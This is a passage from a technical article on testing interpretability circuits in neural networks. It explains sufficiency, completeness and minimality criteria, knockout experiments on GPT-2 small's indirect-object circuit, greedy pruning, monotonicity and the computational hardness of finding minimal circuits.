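The gap between these rungs is serious in medicine. A trial can show that a drug helps patients on average, but nobody can go back and withhold the drug from a patient who took it. That patient's outcome also depended on many unrecorded conditions, so working out whether they would have recovered anyway requires a model of those conditions.

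In a trained network, unlike in medicine, a researcher can observe the counterfactual with one more run. The weights and the prompt fix the logits, apart from tiny rounding differences, and there are no unrecorded conditions, so running x₀ with and without S measures both sides of the inequality above. If the claim is about text that the model samples, the researcher can also use the same random numbers in both runs.

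Joshi and colleagues are still right that an average can mislead. If a knockout lowers the logit difference from 5 to 3 on one prompt and raises it from 3 to 5 on another, the average stays at 4 even though the component affected the output on both prompts. A change in the average, however, does show that the output changed on at least one prompt. Reporting the results for each prompt, which the experiment has already produced, avoids this problem.

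The result still depends on what else is held fixed. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers causes a drop of 0.28 when the rest of the model can respond. The drop is about 0.85 when the eight backups are held at their normal values. Both are answers to clear counterfactual questions about the same heads. The smaller drop is what would happen to the model's answers, and the larger one is closer to what the name movers contribute in the undamaged model.

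Rerunning the network cannot determine which of these questions to ask or which replacement value best represents the absence of a head. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open problem. But once a claim of necessity specifies the question and the replacement value, a knockout is direct evidence for it.

### A case that tests both directions

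Researchers can test a circuit's sufficiency and joint necessity with almost the same code, by knocking out everything outside the circuit and then everything inside it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran both tests in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models designed to be easy to analyze. They forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

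They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The nodes were much smaller than attention heads, such as single neurons and single channels within a head. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15 when all the other nodes were held at their average values over the training data. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%.

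The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. After some pruning by hand, the circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer records where a quotation mark is and whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string.

The search guarantees sufficiency at the chosen loss, although Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the circuits' final logits, a step they are unsure is justified in general. They tested necessity separately by knocking out only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network running. Performance on the tasks collapsed, and the damage was slightly greater for larger circuits. This is good evidence that the network had no intact second route for doing the tasks, because removing such a tiny fraction of the nodes might have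 done little in an ordinary network with backups.

Gao and colleagues ran the second test to check whether the nodes they had kept were the important ones, since replacing nodes with averages removes variation that the model may depend on. They preferred averages to patching between paired prompts because patching had missed parts of some circuits. In one task, for example, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The variable's name is the same in both prompts of a pair, so patching misses the components that copy the name.

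The two tests do not show whether the nodes are specific to their tasks. In the string circuit, the four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may well serve other behaviors. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

In the toy model, requiring a set to pass the tests in both directions rules out sets like {a, b} and {a, c}, but not {a, b, c}, which passes both but lacks d.

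## Testing whether anything relevant is missing

The set {a, b, c} lacks d, but it behaves just like the whole toy model until a or b fails. A researcher can reveal the difference by knocking out the same part in both the circuit and the model. If the model still works and the circuit doesn't, something outside the circuit must be compensating for the loss.

The completeness formula measures this gap, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, for every selection K. Wang and colleagues call it the incompleteness score. The set {a, b, c} has eight possible selections:

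| K | Circuit without K | Model without K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {c} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the eight selections reveal that something is missing. The first row tests sufficiency and the last tests joint necessity, and neither shows a gap. No selection that includes c shows one, because d can't do anything without c. K is informative only if it breaks the circuit's own route and leaves the missing route intact, so knocking out more components does not make the test stricter.

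### Choosing among 67 million knockouts

At ten a second, trying all 2²⁶ selections from the 26 heads would take eleven weeks, and each further head would double the time. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled K in three ways:

- **Random sets:** they drew ten selections at random.
- **Whole classes:** they knocked out one class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers. The circuit should then fail, while the model might have other heads that do the same job.
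- **Greedy search:** they built K one head at a time, looking for large gaps.

The greedy search works as follows:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw ten heads at random from those in the circuit that are not yet in K.
3. Try knocking out each of the ten in addition to K, and measure the effect.
4. Add the head with the largest effect to K.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 2 draws at random, so different runs produce different sets. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the largest gaps, including sets from the middle of a run. Intermediate sets matter because the gap can shrink as a search continues. In the table above, K = {a} has a gap of 1, but adding c brings it back to 0.

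The paper defines "effect" in step 3 in two ways. In the main text, the search maximizes the incompleteness score. The printed algorithm instead chooses the head v that maximizes |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|, the change in the circuit's own score. If a head matters a great deal to both the circuit and the model, removing it would change both scores and leave the gap between them about the same. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose a version, and a search using the printed one could miss some large gaps. The gaps that Wang and colleagues report are real either way, because they selected the final sets by incompleteness score.

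### What the greedy search found

The random sets and whole classes all gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found sets whose knockout left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, which is 87% of the model's original score of 3.56. With a gap of 3.09, the circuit and the model differ by a factor of about 22 in their odds of "Mary" over "John". The sufficiency test also gave 87%, but that unrelated figure is the share of the model's score that the circuit keeps on its own.

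The random sets were probably too large to reveal this. If every selection is equally likely, each head has an even chance of being in K, so a typical K contains about 13 of the 26 heads. The greedy sets that Wang and colleagues list contain four to seven. Only 1.4% of all selections have seven heads or fewer, so ten random draws have about a one in seven chance of including one that small. Removing half the circuit may disable so much that the model fails too, as with {a, c} in the toy model.

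The test with whole classes has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by knocking out the name movers, so repeating that knockout is hardly an independent test. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, which examines how fine-tuning changes the indirect-object circuit, uses only whole classes as K. Small gaps on that test are weak evidence of completeness, because the original circuit had small gaps on it too.

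These are the four greedy sets listed in the paper, sorted by class:

| Previous token | Duplicate token | Induction | S-inhibition | Backups | Negative name movers | Name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | – | 5.5, 5.8 | – | – | – | 9.6, 9.9 |
| 4.11 | – | 5.8 | 8.6 | – | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 |
| 2.2, 4.11 | – | 5.5 | – | – | 10.7 | – |
| 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.8 | – | 11.2 | 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 |

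Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets, because each one mixes heads from several classes. However, all four include at least one induction head and at least one previous token head, which work together to detect that John's name occurs twice. The model may have other ways to detect the repeat that the circuit leaves out. This is only a guess from four sets, and if the search followed the printed algorithm, these heads may appear just because they matter a lot to the circuit. One could check by knocking out one of the sets and repeating the path patching on what remains, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads.

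### A smaller circuit that looked better

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, which they call naive. It has 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate token heads. It leaves out all the backups and both negative name movers.

The naive circuit does better than the full circuit on sufficiency, with half as many heads. Its score is within 0.1 of the model's, or about 97% of it, while the full circuit's score differs by 0.46. A researcher who tested only sufficiency would have good reason to publish the naive circuit without further tests.

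It probably does so well because leaving out the backups lowers the score while leaving out the negative name movers raises it, and the two effects partly cancel. In the full circuit, knocking out the two negative name movers raises the score from 2.62 to 4.07, which is above the whole model's. The sufficiency test compares only totals, so it cannot distinguish a circuit with the right parts from one whose errors offset each other.

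The easier completeness tests do show that the naive circuit is incomplete. When random sets of heads or whole classes are removed from both the model and the circuit, the model's score stays much higher than the circuit's. For example, removing the name movers leaves the naive circuit with no heads whose function is to copy a name to the output, while the model loses only 5% of its score.

Under greedy search, however, the two circuits do about equally badly. (For the naive circuit, Wang and colleagues drew five candidate heads in each round instead of ten, to keep the amount of randomness similar.) Adding 13 heads made the circuit much better at predicting what happens after ordinary damage but did little for the worst cases. Whether that counts as success depends on the circuit's intended use. The full circuit is clearly the better guide to the effect of removing the name movers, but neither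 circuit rules out a surprising result for some other selection of heads.

The worst case found also depends on how thorough the search was. The gap of 3.09 is the largest found in ten runs, and a longer search could only match or exceed it. Comparing the largest gaps of two circuits is fair only if both searches were similarly thorough, and neither figure shows how common large gaps are. The results from random sets give only a rough idea of how common they are, because they come from ten draws out of 67 million.

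### Does the test show that parts are missing?

Niels and Iván object to the formula itself, partly because it includes sufficiency as a special case. They also point out that a circuit can become complete by losing a part, which is odd for a property that is supposed to mean nothing is missing. Their most serious objection is that the formula only removes components, so it cannot show whether adding some would improve the circuit.

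Their own example with two subtasks, in which B2 is a backup for B1, counts against that criticism. The circuit {A, B1} has a perfect score alone, so it passes the sufficiency test. Knocking out B1 lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 but leaves the model's at 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a component. With B2 added, the circuit {A, B1, B2} passes the completeness test.

In general, any gap between F(C \ K) and F(M \ K) must come from components outside the circuit. The two runs use the same inputs and leave the same circuit components running, so they differ only in whether the components outside the circuit are running too. This holds even when a circuit can become complete by losing a part. In the example with two constants that cancel out, {A, +1} becomes complete if one removes +1, but also if one adds the missing −1.

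Niels and Iván are right that the score doesn't show what to add. It doesn't even show whether adding a single component would help, since the missing route might need two. It also doesn't show what kind of component is missing. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applies the test to a circuit in Llama-7B for entity tracking, which means keeping track of things a text has mentioned, and offers two explanations for high incompleteness scores. Other heads may take part in the task all along, or backup heads may become active only after a knockout. The gap would look the same in both cases, as with the second route in the toy model.

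### From "something" to "which heads"

Gong and colleagues try to name the missing heads. Their method, described earlier, removes a chosen set S, here the three name movers, and ranks the other heads by how much their importance grows. To find out whether the highest-ranked heads fill the gap, they compare how the circuit and the model respond to losing S:

r(C) = F(C) − F(C \ S)

D(C) = |r(M) − r(C)|

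Here r(C) is the drop in the circuit's score when S is knocked out, r(M) is the same drop for the model, and D(C) is the difference between them. Suppose a circuit scores 0.5 below the model both before and after the knockout. Its incompleteness score is 0.5 both times, but D(C) is 0 because the circuit and the model lost the same amount. D(C) therefore separates completeness from sufficiency, as Niels and Iván wanted, at least for one choice of S.

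Gong and colleagues started from an incomplete version of the indirect-object circuit and tried adding different sets of eight heads. Lower values of D are better.

| Circuit | D |
|---|---|
| Incomplete circuit | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Published circuit | 0.30 |
| With the eight heads whose importance grew most | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that were most important after the knockout | 0.18 |

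Adding heads at random doesn't help, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The published circuit still has a D of 0.30, about as large as the model's own drop of 0.28 when it loses the name movers. The circuit therefore describes the model's response poorly, even for the knockout that led to the discovery of the backups.

The last row shows how a low D can mislead, since heads that are important after the knockout may be important to the model in general. When Gong and colleagues knocked out that set together with the name movers, the model's predictions on unrelated text shifted by 0.47 in KL divergence, compared with 0.14 for the heads chosen by growth and 0.09 for the published backups. The set with the best completeness score seems to get it partly from heads that the model also uses heavily for other tasks. Anyone who uses D to decide what to add to a circuit should also check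 what else the added heads do.

### Completeness as removal

Chen and colleagues avoid searching through subsets by removing the whole circuit from the model. They call this test of joint necessity completeness. Their example with an AND gate (A1 and A2) and an OR gate (A3 and A4) shows how much the two meanings of completeness differ. The model adds the results of the two gates, so its highest score is 2.

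| Set | Score alone | Model's score without the set | Largest gap under knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2, A3} | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {A1, A3, A4} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A1, A2, A3, A4} | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The set {A1, A2, A3} does the whole task alone, but removing it from the model leaves A4, which still scores a point through the OR gate. The set {A1, A3, A4} passes the removal test perfectly, because removing it leaves only A2, which does nothing without A1, but the set gets only half the score alone.

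Neither set is complete in the first sense. For {A1, A2, A3}, knocking out A3 lowers the circuit's score to 1 but leaves the model's at 2. For {A1, A3, A4}, the circuit's and model's scores differ by 1 even with nothing knocked out. The removal test is quick because it needs only one altered run per input, but it can't detect a missing input to an AND gate.

Chen and colleagues propose searching for the circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and combining the results. Each search misses a type of gate that the other finds, so an edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, an edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and an edge that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include some ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these will look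 like AND edges.

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component of GPT-2 small, 30 times for each component. The results fit the definitions. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

They then added the double search to three existing methods. ACDC removes edges one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, with all the other edges intact. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep by optimization. With noising alone, ACDC and EdgePruning usually find one edge of an OR gate, and EAP finds none because removing either edge has little effect while the other is intact.

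Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on three tasks, including indirect object identification. At equal sizes, removing a circuit from the double search did more harm than removing one from noising alone, and the difference was largest for EAP. The double search also gave more consistent results. They ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. The table shows how much lower the average count was with the double search, for the indirect-object task:

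| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

This supports the idea that the methods give different circuits on different runs partly because they pick one edge of each OR gate by chance. EAP, which picks neither edge, had the least randomness to remove. The table contains only differences, however, so it doesn't show how consistent the circuits became.

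The gates also fit the published account of the indirect-object circuit. When Chen and colleagues matched the edges that ACDC found with the known classes of heads, the AND gates mostly joined heads from different classes. For example, the name movers need input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. The OR gates almost always joined heads from the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, as expected if those heads can substitute for each other. The ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. It is unclear how common each type is, because ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three while the other methods found far fewer OR edges.

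The double search does not guarantee completeness in the first sense. Chen and colleagues assume that each gate connects directly to the output, but real circuits contain gates that feed other gates. In the toy model with two routes, for example, two AND gates feed an OR gate. Suppose a greedy search goes through the model's components in the order a, b, c, d. Noising drops a and b, because the other route still works, and keeps c and d. Denoising drops a, because restoring it alone does nothing, and keeps b, because restoring it completes the route. For the same reasons, it drops c and keeps d. The combined circuit is {b, c, d}, which lacks a. Knocking out c would then stop the circuit from working, while the full model would still work through a and b.

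Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical, since the new circuits do the task no better than the old ones. They suggest that knowing the gates could help in editing models. Deleting an edge to change one behavior should not harm another behavior that uses the edge only as one input of an OR gate.

### Completeness as a share of traced influence

Completeness has a third meaning in the circuit-tracing method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that implements the method. The method uses transcoders, extra networks trained to predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers from their inputs. Each transcoder uses a small number of active features, which are easier to interpret than the layer's own neurons. For a single prompt, the method draws a graph of how strongly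 the tokens and features affect one another and the output.

Transcoders are imperfect, so the graph also has error nodes, which stand for the difference between an MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Nobody can say what an error node represents or what caused it. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of the influence in it comes from error nodes.

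The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from tokens and features rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. Suppose a token affects one feature, which affects a second feature, which affects the output, and at each of the three steps 20% of the input comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because each node gets 80% of its input from a token or feature. But only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the token. This share is the replacement score, a stricter measure.

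Computing the completeness score involves no knockouts, and it describes the intact model on one prompt. It therefore gives no information about backups that are inactive on that prompt. The three meanings can give three different patterns of verdicts, even in the toy model. Suppose that c and d are a spare route that becomes active only when a or b fails, and that an analyst can trace everything that happens in the intact run:

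| Meaning of "complete" | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit and model score alike under every knockout | No | No |
| Removing the circuit destroys the behavior | No | Yes |
| The account traces nearly all the influence on this prompt | Yes | Yes |

A graph can also have a high completeness score and still omit part of what happens in the intact run. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, and Hanna and colleagues note that its graphs often leave out features that matter for attention. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John". A graph of that prompt could trace "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the output without explaining why the name movers attended to "Mary". This omission would not lower the completeness score, because error nodes represent only the transcoders' errors in approximating the MLP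 layers.

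## Testing whether any part is superfluous

The whole model passes every completeness test, because nothing lies outside it. In the toy model with two routes, the set of all five components passes even though e does nothing. Completeness tests detect only missing components, so finding idle ones requires a different experiment.

### Conditional minimality, one head at a time

A head v's score on this test is |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|, where K is the set of other heads removed first. (Wang and colleagues misprint this formula in their main text, but the caption to their results has it right.)

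Head 5.5 is one of four induction heads. Removing the other three left the circuit with a score of 2.12, and removing 5.5 as well lowered the score to 0.97. The change is |0.97 − 2.12| = 1.15, or 32% of the model's score of 3.56. The table gives nine of the 26 results.

| Head | Class | Heads already removed (K) | Score before | Score after | Change, as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
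| 5.5 | Induction | The other three induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 5.8 | Induction | Both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.43 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 | Backup | All other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |
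| 11.9 | Backup | All other name movers, including backup and negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

All 26 heads reach at least 1%, so the circuit passes. Head 9.6 passes even though removing it, with the other two name movers gone, improved the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. This is because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, so it counts gains and losses alike.

That makes sense for the two negative name movers, which lower the score when they are present, but a name mover like 9.6 is supposed to raise it. The result doesn't show that 9.6 is harmful in the intact circuit, where 9.9 and 10.0 are still running, but it isn't evidence that 9.6 helps. Showing that a head helps requires keeping the sign of the change and finding a K for which removing the head lowers the score.

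### What a favorable K proves

K can be chosen in about 34 million ways for each head. Wang and colleagues usually set K to the rest of the head's class, and chose it more carefully when that produced too small a change. The criterion allows this because it requires only one suitable K per head, but the test shows only that each head matters in some damaged version of the circuit.

The weaker claim is right for a backup head, which is supposed to matter only after damage, but it is easy to misread for other heads. For example, the test of head 5.8 begins by removing both negative name movers, and the model never runs in that state outside the test.

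Head 9.9 is the only one that Wang and colleagues tested with nothing else removed. Their figures give the same information about four more heads, because in a class of two, the K for one head is the other head, so the score with K removed is the score with only that other head removed. Removing only 4.11 lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 1.75, and removing only 2.2 lowers it to 2.28. The score rises to 3.13 when only 11.10 is removed and to 3.27 when only 10.7 is removed. So at least five of the 26 heads change the score when removed alone. The published scores don't show whether the other 21 do.

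The scores also can't be added to find the effect of removing several heads together. The changes for the three duplicate token heads, 1.30, 1.06 and 0.45, sum to 2.81, but removing all three lowers the circuit's score by only 2.02. The sum is larger because Wang and colleagues measured each of these heads after removing the other two, when its removal had the most effect.

The two weakest heads, 9.0 and 11.9, may not reach the 1% threshold of 0.036, because with rounding the change for each could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.05. Choosing K freely also makes the threshold easier to reach by luck, since a head with no role in the task may still shift an average slightly under one of millions of possible knockouts. A useful control would run the same search for a favorable K on heads outside the circuit and count how many reach 1%, but the appendix scores only the 26 heads in the circuit. Wang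 and colleagues add that some heads contribute little, but their conclusion that they did not interpret irrelevant nodes seems too strong for 9.0 and 11.9.

### Two parts that cancel

A test that removes parts one at a time can miss a pair of parts that is superfluous as a whole. In Niels and Iván's example, the full set contains component A and two constants, −1 and +1, that cancel out. Each constant passes the test with an empty K, because removing it alone from the full set lowers the score from 1 to 0. The test therefore counts neither constant as superfluous, even though removing both leaves A, which does the task perfectly by itself.

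The set {A, −1} is conditionally minimal, even though removing −1 would improve it. The set scores 0, and removing −1 raises the score to 1, so −1 passes. A also passes, because once −1 is gone, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0. As with head 9.6, this happens because the test takes the absolute value of the change in score, so an increase counts as much as a decrease.

If we merge the two constants into a single component, O, which always outputs 0, then removing O never changes the score, whatever K is. The network and its behavior are the same as before, but it now fails the test because the experimenter has divided it differently. The finer division hid the fact that the two constants are unnecessary together, even though it gave the experimenter more pieces to discard. Anyone claiming minimality therefore needs to say what counts as one part.

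Niels and Iván also divide the network more finely, adding a component Σ that sums the two constants and passes the result on. By the formula, Σ passes the test, although they say it fails because removing it does no harm. If K is the +1 component, removing K makes Σ pass on −1 and the score is 0. Removing Σ as well brings the score back to 1. Σ outputs only 0 in the intact network, but it still counts as a part that matters because it can transmit damage the experimenter has done.

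Their remedy is to test every subset of components for superfluity, and not just every component.

### Four strengths of minimality

Hadad and colleagues arrange the possible tests in order of strength. All four start from a circuit that is sufficient by whatever standard the researcher has chosen:

- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one of its parts makes the circuit insufficient.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any one of its parts makes it insufficient.
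- **Subset-minimal:** removing any selection of its parts, of whatever size, makes it insufficient.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no sufficient circuit anywhere in the model has fewer parts.

They illustrate these with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six parts feed an XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. Part v₁ outputs x₂. Parts v₂ and v₃ both output x₁. Parts v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The XOR of any value with itself is 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is sufficient here if it outputs x₂ for all four combinations of inputs when the output of every missing part is replaced with 0.

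| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six parts | Yes | No | No | No |
| v₁ to v₅ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| v₂, v₄ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| v₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pair in the fourth row works because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Neither part can do this alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, but v₁ does the same job with one part.

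The set v₁ to v₅, which Hadad and colleagues use as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, is also locally minimal. Removing v₂ leaves v₃ uncancelled, removing v₄ leaves v₅ uncancelled, and removing v₁ removes the answer. The full network is a better example because v₆ is the only part that can be removed on its own without harm.

Conditional minimality does not fit into this order. Any locally minimal circuit is also conditionally minimal if both tests use the same threshold, because K can be empty. But in the toy model with two routes, the set {a, b, c, d} is conditionally minimal and not even quasi-minimal, since no single removal makes it fail. A spare route counts as superfluous under all four strengths, but a conditionally minimal circuit can keep it. If a paper reports a "minimal" circuit that includes backup heads, "minimal" can only mean conditionally minimal.

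### Pruning one part at a time

The usual way to look for a small circuit is greedy pruning. The simplest version tries the parts in a fixed order and removes each one for good if what remains is still sufficient. On the XOR network it goes like this:

| Part tried | What the rest would output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| v₆ | x₂ | Remove |
| v₅ | x₁ | Keep |
| v₄ | x₁ | Keep |
| v₃ | x₁ XOR x₂ | Keep |
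| v₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | Keep |
| v₁ | 0 | Keep |

Pruning stops with five parts, although one is enough. A second pass or a different order gives the same result, because v₆ is the only part that can be removed on its own. To shrink the circuit further, the procedure would have to remove v₂ and v₃ together, since removing either one alone breaks the circuit.

Setting removed units to their average output instead of zero would fix Niels and Iván's example, but not one that Hadad and colleagues give. Two hidden units both output x when the input x is positive and 0 otherwise, a third outputs x, and the network computes the first minus the second plus the third. On inputs from 0 to 1, the third unit alone is sufficient. Removing just one of the other two breaks the network, and so does replacing it with its average, because its output varies with the input. The network can have any number of such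 pairs. With a hundred pairs, greedy pruning keeps all 201 hidden units, although one is sufficient.

### When adding a part does harm

These failures all occur because adding a part to some sufficient circuit makes it insufficient. For example, v₁ is sufficient alone, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. A standard of sufficiency is monotonic if adding parts to a sufficient circuit always leaves it sufficient.

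With a monotonic standard, one pass of greedy pruning always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. If the pass ended at C and a smaller set inside C were also sufficient, C would have a part that the smaller set lacks. When the pass tested that part for removal, all of the smaller set was still in the circuit, so by monotonicity the circuit would have been sufficient without the part, and the pass would have removed it. Since the part is still in C, no such smaller set exists.

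Pruning may not find the smallest circuit in the model. If a model has one route with two parts and another with five, and pruning happens to remove a part of the short route first, the long route will be left.

Monotonicity is most likely to fail when some components lower the score, and GPT-2 small has at least two such components. Suppose that a circuit counts as sufficient if it scores within 0.5 of the model's 3.56. According to Wang and colleagues' appendix, their circuit scores 3.27 without the negative name mover 10.7, which is sufficient, but adding 10.7 back lowers the score to 2.62, which is not.

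In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often adding components to a passing circuit makes it fail in two Qwen3 language models. They replaced the activation of every component outside a circuit with that component's activation from another prompt of the same task. The circuit passed if this changed the model's output probabilities less than a fifth as much as replacing every component's activation did. They then added random components to circuits that had passed and tested them again. If the standard were monotonic, all the enlarged circuits would have passed, but 83% failed in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 56% failed in the 8-billion-parameter model.

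The passing threshold probably explains part of this. Pruning tends to leave a circuit only just above the threshold, so slight interference is enough to push it below. That fits the results for the larger model, where the failed circuits stayed close to the threshold. In the smaller model, they fell further below it as Tsui and colleagues added more components, so the added components were doing real harm.

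Tsui and colleagues describe a simple change to the standard that restores monotonicity. They count any set that contains a sufficient circuit as passing, even if the set itself does not work. This standard is monotonic by definition and leaves the subset-minimal circuits unchanged, but checking a set may mean searching all its subsets.

Hadad and colleagues' stricter standard lets the parts outside the circuit take any value they could have over a range of inputs. It is also monotonic if those values can occur in any combination. Moving a part into the circuit only fixes it at one of the values already allowed, so the worst case cannot get worse. Their proof assumes that the parts inside the circuit stay fixed at their values in the full model. In an ordinary sufficiency test, those parts recompute their outputs from altered inputs, so the guarantee may not hold.

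### Finding the smallest circuit from what breaks the model

With a monotonic standard, knockouts of the full model also show how small a sufficient circuit can be. Hadad and colleagues prove that a smallest sufficient circuit is then a smallest set that overlaps with every breaking set, meaning every set whose removal destroys the behavior.

Every sufficient circuit shares at least one part with every breaking set. If it shared none with some breaking set, removing that set would leave the circuit intact. By monotonicity, the remaining model would then be sufficient, so the removal would not break the behavior. Conversely, any set C that shares a part with every breaking set is sufficient. The parts outside C share nothing with C, so they cannot form a breaking set, and removing them leaves the behavior intact.

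Hadad and colleagues turn the test for superfluous parts into a search. Niels and Iván's backup example is small enough to illustrate it. In that example, A does half the task and either B1 or B2 can do the rest.

1. Remove each component alone. Only the removal of A lowers the model's score, so {A} is a breaking set. The smallest set that overlaps with it is {A} itself, which scores 0.5 and is not sufficient.
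2. Remove pairs, skipping any that contain A. The only one is {B1, B2}, and it is a breaking set. The smallest sets that overlap with both breaking sets are {A, B1} and {A, B2}. The first scores 1, so it is sufficient.

No smaller circuit can be sufficient, because no single component belongs to both breaking sets. If the search stops early, it still gives a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit.

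Hadad and colleagues tried this on a network of 31 neurons that recognizes handwritten digits, using one image at a time and breaking sets of up to three neurons. Greedy pruning never found a circuit smaller than the minimum, as the theory requires, and in some runs it reached the minimum. The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the model, because the 31 neurons have about 5,000 subsets of three or fewer, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 498,000.

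Without monotonicity, the supposed minimum may not be the smallest sufficient set. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the behavior, so a set that overlaps with every breaking set must contain all five, even though v₁ alone is sufficient.

### What no fast method can promise

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size, like finding a small necessary one, is NP-hard, even if the sufficient circuit has to match the model on only one input. The problem stays hard for shallow networks. It is harder still if the circuit has to match on every possible input, because just checking a proposed circuit may require a search through the inputs.

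Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of fast method for finding a circuit close to the smallest. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none can get as close as one likes given more computing time. They also rule out methods that are only usually right or only usually fast. Counting the sufficient circuits is hard too, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether the one they found is rare or one of thousands.

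The single-input problem has one advantage, which is that it translates efficiently into the problem of satisfying a logical formula, for which good software exists. This software isn't guaranteed to be fast, but it often works well in practice.

Several weaker questions are tractable. One can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, although this does not measure their effect on the output. One can also find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. If the toy model's components are ordered a, b, c, d, e, removing the first two leaves {c, d, e}, which works, and removing the first three leaves {d, e}, which fails. The search ends after these two tests, which show that {c, d, e} is sufficient and stops working without c. The circuit still contains e, which is superfluous, and the search does not detect this.

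The table compares the methods for a model with 144 parts, the number of heads in GPT-2 small. Each test runs a candidate circuit on all the chosen inputs.

| Method | Guarantee in general | Guarantee with a monotonic standard | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | Quasi-minimal | At most 8 |
| One pass of greedy pruning | Finds a quasi-minimal circuit along the way | Subset-minimal | 144 |
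| Repeated passes until nothing changes | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | At most 10,440 |
| Every set, smallest first | Cardinally minimal | Cardinally minimal | Up to about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains much of the trouble with automated circuit discovery. ACDC is fast, so it is unlikely to be solving a problem that is hard in general. In their view, it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can contain many idle parts. They have not determined whether a fast method can find a subset-minimal circuit, whatever its size, in general. If the standard is monotonic, one greedy pass can find one.

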